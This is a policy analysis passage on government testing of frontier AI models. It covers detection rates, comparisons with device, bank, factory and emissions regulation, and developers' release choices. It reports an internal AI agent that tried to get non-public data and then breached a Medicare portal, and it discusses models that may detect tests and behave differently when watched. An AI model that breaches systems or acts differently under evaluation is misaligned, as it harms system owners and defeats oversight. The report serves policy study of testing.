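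The consequences appear to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's contact with three other government websites as entirely normal. But according to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

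This case shows that a country with no frontier developer can still be exposed to what happens inside a foreign one, and may learn of an incident very late. Australian testing might not have prevented the breach, because the agent was an internal one without the usual public safeguards, and Australia might have learned nothing about it from testing a finished product. The government's own monitoring also failed to detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the official investigation would examine why.

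On 25 May, less than four weeks before the breach, Australia's institute had agreed with UK AISI, a better-equipped tester, to share research findings. The agreement did not help in this case because UK AISI could not warn Australia about something that only OpenAI was in a position to know.

#### Information without power

Test results may not change a release even when they arrive before launch. OpenAI included results from an early version of UK AISI's Astra simulations in its safety document, so it knew about the behaviour when it launched the model and relied on filters and monitoring to prevent attacks. That may have been a reasonable decision, and there is no sign that UK AISI objected, but the institute could not have delayed the launch.

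Other governments often learn of British results later than the developer does. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, but the findings became public two weeks after the model's release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. An ally that relied on the public report would have had no warning during those two weeks that attackers might soon have access to a much stronger tool.

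### Whether one well-equipped tester is enough

There is a good case against having every government test every model. A developer's fix usually reaches every country, so a second institute that repeats the first one's work may be wasting scarce staff and computing power.

The basic formula supports this objection. If a behaviour appears in 5% of runs, an institute that makes 40 runs has an 87% chance of finding it. A second institute that adds ten identical runs raises the combined chance to 92%, and a third that adds two more raises it by less than one percentage point. Extra testers also increase the chance of an accident like UK AISI's in July.

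The objection holds when the institute shares its findings with everyone who needs them and a fix applies worldwide. The second condition is often realistic. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that developers can keep a trained model identical across markets and change only its documentation. They also cite the view that the EU's code of practice could become a global baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would be expensive. On either view, people in different countries would mostly use the same underlying model, so a repair to it would reach them all.

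Safeguards outside the model are easier to vary. A developer can use different filters for different customers, or offer a newer version in one country than in another, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States. A reassuring test of one version is then weak evidence about the other. The same would apply if a local company added its own filters and instructions to a foreign model and sold it, because the original tester would not have tested that combination.

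Testing can also miss risks that appear only in some languages. In June 2026 AISI published tests of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The tests covered five languages, which is more than many tests cover but still leaves out most of the world's languages. A safeguard that works in English might fail in Swahili, and an institute in Nairobi would be much better placed to check. Testers in London or Washington also have little reason to check whether a chatbot's answers about an election break Brazilian law.

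The position is more mixed for infrastructure. Any good tester could discover that an agent tends to look for a way in after a website refuses it access, and UK AISI's simulations were designed to find very similar behaviour. But a foreign institute was unlikely to discover that an old Medicare portal would carry out instructions sent by a stranger through its public reporting page. Australia could have looked for that weakness by testing its own systems, without early access to any model.

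Relying on one tester also means relying on its blind spots, even if it shares everything and every country uses the same version. In the example above, the institute could not raise its chance above 70% by repeating its tests, but ten runs by a second institute with different methods could. A government with a small budget would therefore gain little by repeating UK AISI's tests with fewer runs. It would do better to rely on UK AISI's findings where it can get them, and use its own runs to test languages, local systems and situations that UK AISI has not tried.

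## What other industries show about uneven testing and missed hazards

Governments have been testing frontier models for only about three years, too short a time to show whether countries that test less also miss more hazards. Older industries have longer records. Researchers have compared two approval systems for medical devices, two sets of bank examiners and two rates of factory inspection, and a small university team measured diesel cars' exhaust on the road instead of in the laboratory. These studies vary a good deal in how well they separate the effect of testing from other factors.

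### Medical devices under two approval systems

In the 2000s, a company could sell a new medical device in the EU if it performed as intended and was likely to be safe, and only some high-risk devices needed clinical testing. In the United States, the company had to show in clinical trials that a high-risk device was reasonably safe and effective, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) examined whether devices that reached Europe first had more safety problems later.

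The researchers searched company announcements and databases for new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices, and found 309 that had received EU approval between 2005 and 2010. Of these, 206 also received US approval, 129 of them after their EU approval. The researchers then looked for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. They found at least one for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%).

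The estimated hazard ratio was 2.9 after adjusting for time, medical field, approval route and company size. At any given time after approval, an EU-first device with no previous alert or recall was therefore about 2.9 times as likely as a US-first one to have its first. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2) because so few US-first devices had alerts or recalls. NeuroNews reported a ratio of 4.6 for recalls alone.

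The main weakness is that companies chose where to apply first, and a company with an untried design might well prefer the authority that asks for less evidence. The EU-first devices could then have been riskier from the start, and would have had more recalls even if both authorities had tested equally well. The researchers could adjust for a device's medical field, but not for how confident its maker was in the design.

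The choice of sample may also have made the American group look safer. The study included only devices that reached the European market, so it would have missed any American device that failed badly in its first year and was never taken to Europe. Of the 232 EU-first devices, 103 (44%) had no American approval. Some of their makers may never have applied, and others may have been unable to produce the trial results that American rules required. In the second case, the stricter rules kept some doubtful devices away from American patients.

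European patients also used many of these devices earlier. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives the median gap between European and American approval as 1 month for devices that took the quickest common American route and 36.3 months for those that needed new full approval. Problems with the second group therefore had about three more years to emerge in Europe, and a maker could correct a flaw there before selling the device to Americans. A hazard ratio partly corrects for this by comparing devices after the same length of time, but it does not account for how many patients used them. Hwang told TCTMD that when a device is approved before its clinical trial, European doctors hardly use it until the results come out, so early use in Europe may have been lighter than the approval dates suggest.

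Comparing strictly and lightly tested products can be badly misleading if the products differed in risk to begin with, as an American study shows. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) compared 28,556 devices that had reached the American market by two routes, one stricter than the other. Devices on the stricter route had 2.7 times the hazard of recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. That route exists for the devices that can do the most harm, so these figures don't show that strict review makes devices dangerous. In the comparison between Europe and America, the riskier devices were probably in the lightly tested group instead. If so, the figure of 2.9 overstates the effect of the difference in testing.

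Strict approval processes still miss many serious faults. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk medical devices that American regulators approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had faced a serious recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. Yet 71.7% of the recalls had causes that predated the device's sale, so many of the faults were probably present for testers to find. Few features of the devices or their trials predicted which devices would be recalled.

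Hwang and colleagues give good evidence that patients in the market with lighter approval requirements encountered more hazards, but much weaker evidence about how many of those hazards stricter testing would have caught.

### Banks that two regulators examine in turn

American banks provide a cleaner comparison because a schedule, rather than the bank, usually determines who examines it next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied commercial banks chartered by state governments. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting these banks every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

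State and federal examiners use the same scale. They rate a bank from 1 (soundest) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give it an overall rating. The researchers had the results of on-site examinations from 1996 to 2010. In the April 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues counted which examiners had changed the overall rating:

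| Type of state-chartered bank | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve members | 73% | 35% |
| Non-members, examined by the FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

According to the paper's summary, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Based on the shares in the table, the ratio was about 1.6 for all banks and 2.7 for Federal Reserve members. Ratings of 3 or worse signal real concern, and federal examiners made 69% of the downgrades to that level, a little over twice the state share.

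Because federal and state examiners rotated, the researchers could compare each bank with itself, which rules out the explanation that federal examiners gave lower ratings because they were responsible for weaker banks. For the pattern to reflect the banks' real condition, banks across the country would have had to get worse when a federal examiner was due and recover in time for the state one. A bad year for the economy could not easily produce the pattern either, because some banks were on the opposite schedule from others. The result barely changed when the researchers accounted for each bank's size, profits and capital. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

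The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state examiners, objected to a draft of the paper in a letter. CSBS (2012) pointed out that state and federal staff often work together, even on examinations that one of them formally leads, and settle most ratings jointly. This limits the study, but it probably makes the measured gap too small, because examiners who consult each other should give more similar ratings. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they left out the larger non-member banks, which state and FDIC examiners inspect together.

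CSBS also rejected the idea that a harsher rating must be the correct one. Rotation shows only that one examiner is stricter than the other, so the researchers looked at what happened to the banks. A bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" if its federal ratings had been harsher than its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual. But a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so this outcome depends partly on how strict the examiners are. Bank failures are a better check, and the gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. This is only a correlation across states, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove cause.

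The study mainly covers small, healthy banks. A bank joined the rotation only if its last rating was 1 or 2, and Federal Reserve members also had to have less than $10 billion in assets. The findings therefore provide little direct evidence about the giant banks at the centre of the 2008 crisis, as CSBS complained.

Two of the reasons for the gap are relevant to AI testing. State examiners were more lenient when their local economy was weak, and a one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap by about half. They were stricter in states that had more experienced examiners and spent more of their budget on training. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the banks' assets made no clear difference. The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners were corrupt or hoping for jobs at the banks.

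Banks also prepared for the stricter federal examiner by reporting more bad loans, higher expenses and lower profits in the two quarters before an examination. The researchers call this window-dressing, though reporting a bad loan sooner is also a benefit of strict supervision. Some of that benefit seems to have disappeared when rotation began. Both regulators had previously examined the banks in every cycle. After the change, the rotating banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar banks and thrifts that stayed under purely federal supervision.

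### Extra inspections at factories in Gujarat

The bank study compares strict examinations with lenient ones. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested more frequent inspections, and it suggests that regulators should not simply carry out more of them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of factories. They chose the group at random, so any later difference from the other factories should be due to the extra inspections. A summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, gives the sample as 960 plants.

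The regulator made the extra visits as planned. In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet the treatment plants increased their compliance only slightly.

The likely explanation is how the regulator used its inspectors before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues estimated that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten, so inspectors were already visiting many of the worst polluters. The researchers required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, so most went to ordinary plants, where inspectors found violations but seldom extreme ones. These smaller violations had few consequences because the regulator largely reserved costly penalties for extreme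 polluters. According to Duflo and colleagues, the average extra inspection cost a plant about half as much as a normal one. Managers who were cited but not seriously penalized had little reason to buy new equipment.

To measure the value of targeting, the team used about 10,000 records of dealings between plants and the regulator to build a statistical model of how each responds to the other. In simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Because the extra visits were assigned at random, there is strong evidence that they achieved little. The threefold figure is less certain because it depends on the model, and the researchers describe poor targeting as a hypothesis.

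Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Even so, the regulator chose among plants much better than a lottery would have.

### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Choosing the right car to inspect would not have helped regulators who used only the standard test for diesel emissions. New car models had to pass that test in a laboratory, running on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, asked for road tests of diesels sold in the United States. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University carried them out and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014).

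Researchers tested three cars with portable equipment that measures the exhaust while the car is moving. The routes covered a range of driving conditions typical of large American cities, and one car also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that two of the three also went through a laboratory test at the California regulator's site, so the researchers could compare those two cars under both methods.

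One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide on the road, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Volkswagen later admitted that software in its cars recognised the laboratory test and kept emissions low during it.

More laboratory tests would not have exposed this. Software that reliably recognises the test creates a complete blind spot (c = 1 in the earlier formula), so the chance of detection stays at zero however many tests are run. Measuring just three of the same cars on the road revealed the problem, on a very small budget. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387, roughly a third of the team's proposed budget.

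The study tested only three cars, so it could not show how common the problem was among diesels. Road tests are also harder to repeat than laboratory ones because traffic, hills and weather change, and some excess over a laboratory limit might reflect harder driving. The road measurements alone could not establish why the Volkswagens polluted so much or whether the company had intended it. ICCT (2014), a wider analysis published in October, combined the American results with European data and covered 15 cars and 97 trips over more than 6,400 kilometres. Most of the European data came from members of a working group that was preparing to add road tests to the EU's approval process. European officials were therefore already planning to change how cars were tested as well as the limits.

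### What carries over to AI testing

The Gujarat experiment qualifies the earlier argument for testing every release. In the example with four releases, ten runs on each gave a 40% chance of finding the behaviour, but forty runs on the right release would give 87%. A government should therefore concentrate its runs on one release if it can pick the right one at least 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Early capability scores might make that possible for hacking skills. They would help less with behaviour nobody has seen before, so in that case it makes more sense to spread the runs.

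The bank study gives reason not to judge testing institutes by their budgets or staff numbers, since examiners' training and experience were better predictors of strictness. It also suggests that a government with an economic stake in a company may be more lenient with it. For the leading AI developers, that government would mainly be the United States. The comparison is limited, because American officials also see these models as a security risk, and the export controls of June 2026 were not lenient.

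AI models are much easier to change after testing than medical devices. Of the devices approved in both America and Europe, 37% entered the American market through a supplement to an existing approval, a process for reviewing changes to a device. American and British AI testers have no comparable power to review an update. A developer can alter a model's filters overnight, and Anthropic replaced two of its Mythos models within three months. If a fault in a model took 2.6 years to appear, as in the median device recall, the developer might already have carried it into several newer models. But models are also easier to repair. A developer can correct a model on its own servers for every user at once, while a surgeon may have to operate to replace a faulty implant.

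The device study's method may not work for AI. Hwang and colleagues could compare the EU and the United States because companies launched many devices in one market before the other. If a developer releases the same model everywhere on the same day, a country that tests thoroughly and one that does not test will face much the same hazards. Finding equal harm in both would not show that testing was useless, because the first country's tests might have protected both. When developers stagger a release, the order can also be the reverse of the one for devices. Mythos 5.1 went first to organisations in the United States, the country with perhaps the deepest testing, so Americans were the first to face any hazards the testers had missed.

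Identical copies of a model make it easier to compare the institutes that test it. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would have both regulators assess the same bank at the same time, and CSBS agreed, provided that they worked independently. The researchers had to use bank examinations a year or more apart. Two AI institutes could test the same version of a model in the same week, without sharing results until both had finished. Any difference in their findings would then come from their methods, their effort or chance, and repeated runs would reduce the effect of chance.

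The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel to a model that detects a test. Engineers wrote the cars' software to lower emissions during the test, so the laboratory results were predictably too low. A model, however, may come to detect tests without anyone intending it, and the effect on its behaviour is harder to predict. Astra may have behaved worse in simulations than it would in real use, while another model might behave better when it detects signs of a test, as the cars did.

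Testers also have no safe equivalent of driving the car out of the laboratory. The closest is letting an agent work on the real internet, which puts outsiders at risk, as in UK AISI's July runs. More realistic simulations are safer, but a capable model may still notice their flaws. Developers can also check records of how people use a model after release, which is closer to a road test, but by then any harm may already have happened.

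## How testing rules affect where and when developers release models

A developer with a finished model decides country by country whether to sell it, when, and in what form. A demanding test can change that decision by making a launch slower or riskier. Economists and lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage when a company chooses where or how to release a product in order to come under a less demanding regulator. There are clear reasons an AI developer might do this, but so far there is little evidence that any has done it to avoid a government's tests.

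### The decision for one country

The developer's expected gain from releasing a model in one country is:

revenue over the model's life − revenue lost to testing delay − compliance cost − (chance of an adverse finding × its cost)

Suppose a developer will sell a model for 12 months before replacing it. Testing in one country delays the launch there by two months, compliance costs $20 million, and there is a 10% chance that the regulator will issue an order costing the developer $200 million.

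| | Market worth 40 a month | Market worth 5 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 12 months | 480 | 60 |
| Lost to the two-month delay | −80 | −10 |
| Compliance cost | −20 | −20 |
| Expected cost of an order | −20 | −20 |
| Expected gain | 360 | 10 |

The developer will enter the large market two months late. It may skip the small one, because a gain of 10 is barely worth its lawyers' and engineers' time. If the chance of an order rose to 15%, the gain would disappear.

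The same rules are a greater burden in a small market because, of the costs they impose, only the cost of delay falls with sales. A small country that copied the EU's fines, which depend on worldwide turnover, would add to this burden. If the cost of an order to the developer were instead proportional to sales, at 25 in the small market, the expected gain there would be 27.5.

Twelve months is also a long time for a developer to sell one frontier model. If the developer replaced the model after three months, a two-month delay would reduce the expected gain in the large market to zero. But customers may keep paying for the previous model while they wait, so the delay costs the developer only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. A minor update may bring in very little extra revenue, so a developer might skip it in a country with strict testing rules and wait for the next big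 release.

### When a finding in one country costs sales everywhere

A published finding can put off customers in other countries or prompt other regulators to act. Suppose an adverse finding would cost the developer another 1,000 in sales elsewhere. With a 10% chance of such a finding, that adds 100 to the expected cost of each launch. The developer still expects to gain 260 from launching in the large market, but now expects to lose 90 in the small one.

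Now suppose a second small country has the same rules and the same number of customers, but its tester has only a 1% chance of finding the problem. The expected cost of an order there is 2 and the expected loss of sales elsewhere is 10, so the developer gains 18 by entering. It would release in the second country but not in the one with the thorough tester.

This assumes that the problem stays hidden if the thorough tester never sees the model. If there were a 95% chance that another institute or customers would expose it anyway, the thorough tester would add only 5 to the expected loss elsewhere, and the developer would gain slightly by entering. A tester that reports a fault privately before launch may save the developer money, since fixing a fault quietly usually costs less than a public incident. Developers therefore have most reason to avoid a tester that is thorough, works in a small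 market, and publishes its findings or can act on them.

### Voluntary and binding tests

When testing is voluntary and the tester can't block a release, a developer has little reason to move it. The developer can launch on its planned date without facing an order from the tester, so the small market in the example would be worth nearly 60. The developer can also refuse the test, though this would bring some bad publicity.

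A binding test can change the calculation, but the effect depends largely on when the regulator may act. China's filing process can hold up a launch, so it adds a delay as well as the risk of refusal. The EU has no approval stage, so a developer can launch there on the same day as everywhere else and deal with the AI Office afterwards. Without the two-month delay, the small market in the example would be worth 20 and the large one 440. EU enforcement therefore gives a developer some reason to stay out of Europe but less reason to delay launching there.

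*Passing The Buck*, a commentary by AI Central, noted in August 2026 that of the EU, Britain and the United States, only the EU had reached active enforcement. Congress had passed no federal AI law, and none of the 37 bills announced in May for the British parliamentary session concerned AI. If binding tests push releases away from Western markets, the effect should appear first in the EU, and mostly after August 2026.

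The United States is harder to classify. In May 2026, *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) described Washington as moving towards mandatory evaluation, but the June executive order left access voluntary. A developer planning a launch a year ahead may still allow for stricter rules. An American company also can't avoid its home government's review by launching in another market. If it holds a launch for 30 days while officials test the model, it loses a month of sales in every country, unless it can use that time for other work the model needs before launch.

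Where a developer releases a model can also determine who may test it. UK AISI tests models by agreement, so it could test Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had released the model only to selected partners. The Commission's compulsory powers probably begin only when a model reaches the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that these powers cover models before release, but the wording of the Act makes this doubtful for a wholly new model. A developer that keeps such a model out of the EU would probably avoid compulsory testing by the Commission, the regulator with the strongest legal right to examine models.

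### What a developer can do instead of releasing everywhere

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of the examples below come from this report.

| Option | Example | Effect on government testing |
|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere at once | Most models from the four companies | Any government can at least open an ordinary account |
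| Stagger the launch | Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late | Later countries wait, unless the developer offers early access |
| Withhold the model from a country | Meta's multimodal Llama 3 models, in Europe | A regulator whose powers depend on a local launch may lose them |
| Offer a reduced version | Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5 | An ordinary account shows only the reduced version |
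| Restrict it to vetted customers | Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind | The developer or its home government largely decides who may test |
| Use it only inside the company | An OpenAI research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in | Outsiders may not know that the model exists |

A developer may restrict a model's release for safety reasons, so governments should not assume that it is trying to escape testing. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary, observes that companies used to keep their best models for paying customers mainly for commercial reasons, while Anthropic restricted Mythos to reduce the risk of misuse and give defenders time. The EU's guidance on systemic risk suggests staged access as a safety measure, so a developer that restricts a model may be following the rules.

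Other arrangements follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", from avoidance and evasion. It gives the historical example of seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that were legally unmodified. One strategy it discusses for AI is keeping a model at a distance from the EU market. The law firm Weil advises American providers of general-purpose models who want to stay outside the AI Act to exclude use in the EU from their contracts.

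Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that little such behaviour in response to the Act had been documented, so their taxonomy mostly predicts what companies might do. They also cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models. That might deter a small company, but it is tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue. A long delay or an order to withdraw a model would matter far more to a frontier developer.

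### Keeping a model inside the company

Developers would rarely withhold a model permanently just to avoid a test, because they would give up all the revenue from selling it. But a developer can also make money from a model by using it to speed up its own research, and every released model spends some time inside the company first. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. If a country made developers wait longer for approval, they could keep using their models internally during the wait.

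*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) compares how four sets of rules treat companies' internal use of their AI models: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It argues that internal use deserves attention because companies often remove safeguards from internal models and give them permissions that no customer gets. An internal research agent might be able to change company code or start a training run. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was also internal.

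Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules, including scope that is often unclear. For example, the California and New York laws cover models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. The proposed federal law would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only to models deployed outside the company.

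The rules also call for assessments at fixed points, while an internal model can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal risks, but not the test results behind them.

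Regulators also cannot ask about a model unless they know it exists. Users, researchers and journalists notice a public launch, but people outside the company may never learn of an internal one. Under the EU code, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. Kwon and Casper analyse legal texts rather than company behaviour, so their paper shows that developers could use these gaps, not that any has kept a model internal to do so.

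#### Whether the AI Act covers internal models

Pistillo, of the evaluation company Apollo Research, describes several ways the AI Act might apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use. One relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is roughly a model connected to the software and tools it needs to do a job. The Act applies to providers who put AI systems "into service" in the Union, wherever they are based, and it defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer whose staff in Dublin use an internal coding agent might therefore be covered.

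The Act's rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, but Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in operational use inside a company would count as placed on the market, because companies usually connect them to tools and internal software.

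The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service, but Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends once staff start using the system for their work. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exclusion should not cover a company using AI to build its next commercial model.

Weil reads the Act differently. It says the Act generally does not cover a purely internal model, as long as the model is not essential to any product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Freshfields, another law firm, lists some internal processes among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, alongside access through an app or a cloud service.

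The disagreement may be narrower than it seems. On Weil's reading, a model that only summarises staff meetings would probably be outside the Act. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products is much closer to being essential for them, and Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. The location condition would still apply, so a developer that used such a model only in California would have a stronger case that it was not for "own use in the Union".

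The Hugging Face break-in made the question more urgent. In September, Andrš (2026) pointed out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's own report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the attack to a research model used only internally. She argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. Pistillo calls the issue an open question. A company that considers its model exempt is unlikely to notify the Commission about it, so the first dispute may begin with an accident.

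### Documented delays and their reasons

GovAI's report is the best available evidence on whether regulation changes where developers release models. Its researchers collected 375 language model releases between June 2018 and May 2026 and compared each launch in the EU and Britain with the launch in the United States. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

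The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The total of 68 apparently adds separate counts for the two markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Products that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than text products. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other regulation had caused a delay. Euronews (2026) reported that companies also commonly blame the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. Companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to blame it for delays, and admitting that a product was unfinished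 is more embarrassing. GovAI relied on public sources, so this bias is hard to correct for completely.

The table below adds individual cases from several sources.

| Product and place | What happened | Reason given | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | The privacy regulator restricted it | Use of personal data | Privacy |
| Multimodal Llama 3 models, Europe, 2024 | Meta suspended the launch | Competition, privacy and AI rules together | Mixed |
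| Sora, EU and Britain, as of January 2025 | Unavailable after its launch elsewhere | European regulation in general | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic restricted it to selected partners | Risk of misuse | None; the developer's choice |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, June 2026 | Anthropic suspended both | US national security | Export controls |
| Mythos 5.1, outside the US, September 2026 | Anthropic withheld it | None | Unknown |

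The accounts of the Llama and Sora cases do not single out one cause. ActuIA, a French AI news site, presents Meta's decision as a way to avoid three EU laws at once. A strongly worded article in Fortune (2025) blamed European law for the absence of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and for delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Even a company that cites the AI Act may not be referring to testing, since the code of practice under the Act also covers transparency and copyright. Copyright is not the main stated reason in any of the six cases.

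There is no documented case of a developer delaying a model's release in a country, or withholding it, because of that government's testing. The closest is probably Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic may have kept in the United States because the US government wanted it to. But the reported White House request was about which governments could test new models, not where companies could sell them.

Some details of GovAI's results also suggest that testing did not cause the delays. European and American developers got API access to Claude 3 Opus on the same day, and only the web app came later to Europe. A rule against releasing an untested model would presumably have delayed both the API and the app. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than twice the overall rate, although all four companies faced the same data protection and AI laws. Britain had far more pre-release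 testing than the EU and fewer delays, as one would expect if voluntary testing does not deter releases. However, this comparison is weak because much of the study period came before UK AISI existed, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to how strictly and clearly Britain and the EU applied data protection law.

The study can't rule out that binding tests affect where or when developers release models. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reported that the researchers warned that enforcement might create new barriers. The study also compared launch dates with those in the United States, so it would miss a delay if a developer held back a model everywhere while one government tested it.

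Delays and non-releases have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain, but they limited several specialised models to selected organisations. In June, the US export controls cut off everyone's access to two Anthropic models. GovAI's researchers suggest that American security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

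### Why developers release in strict markets anyway

The EU is too large for most developers to ignore. Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* puts the EU market at about 450 million people. In the earlier example, the market worth 40 a month stayed attractive despite the delay, the compliance cost and the risk of losing sales elsewhere. A large market can therefore impose stricter testing than a small one before developers stay away.

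A developer also can't avoid the AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act covers foreign companies that supply models to the EU market. It can also cover AI systems from providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. To avoid these rules, a company has to give up European customers, or at least withhold the model from them, which costs much more than registering an office in another country.

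Developers of general-purpose models cannot shop around the EU's 27 members for a lenient tester, because the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for these models centrally. The risk is greater with the Act's national "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that companies may look for the most favourable sandbox if countries run them differently. She also doubts that sandboxes will attract many companies, because joining is voluntary and does not mean a system is presumed to comply with the Act.

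A developer that stays in a strict market must decide whether to follow that market's rules everywhere or maintain separate versions. Suppose its other markets bring in 200 a month, or 2,400 a year, and a separate European version would cost 60. If the developer sold the stricter version everywhere and sales in those other markets fell by 1% because customers liked it less, it would lose 24, so selling one version would be cheaper. If sales fell by 5%, it would lose 120 and should build the separate version.

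The "Brussels effect" is the idea that EU rules spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. A Mondaq commentary expects the AI Act to influence other countries as the EU's data protection law did, but that law's record in AI is mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how developers write different terms for different places. OpenAI has a separate European privacy policy, Anthropic's policy has a section for residents of Brazil, and Meta tells users not to upload images of people from Illinois or Texas without legal authority. Rules that a company can satisfy with a document or a regional filter are therefore less likely to spread than rules that require it to retrain the model.

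Similar rules in several countries make it cheaper for a developer to release a single version of a model in all of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the bills and rules were converging in broad outline but still differed in definitions and scope. A developer might be able to use one set of tests for several regulators, but would have to check whether each regulator's rules covered the same models and risks.

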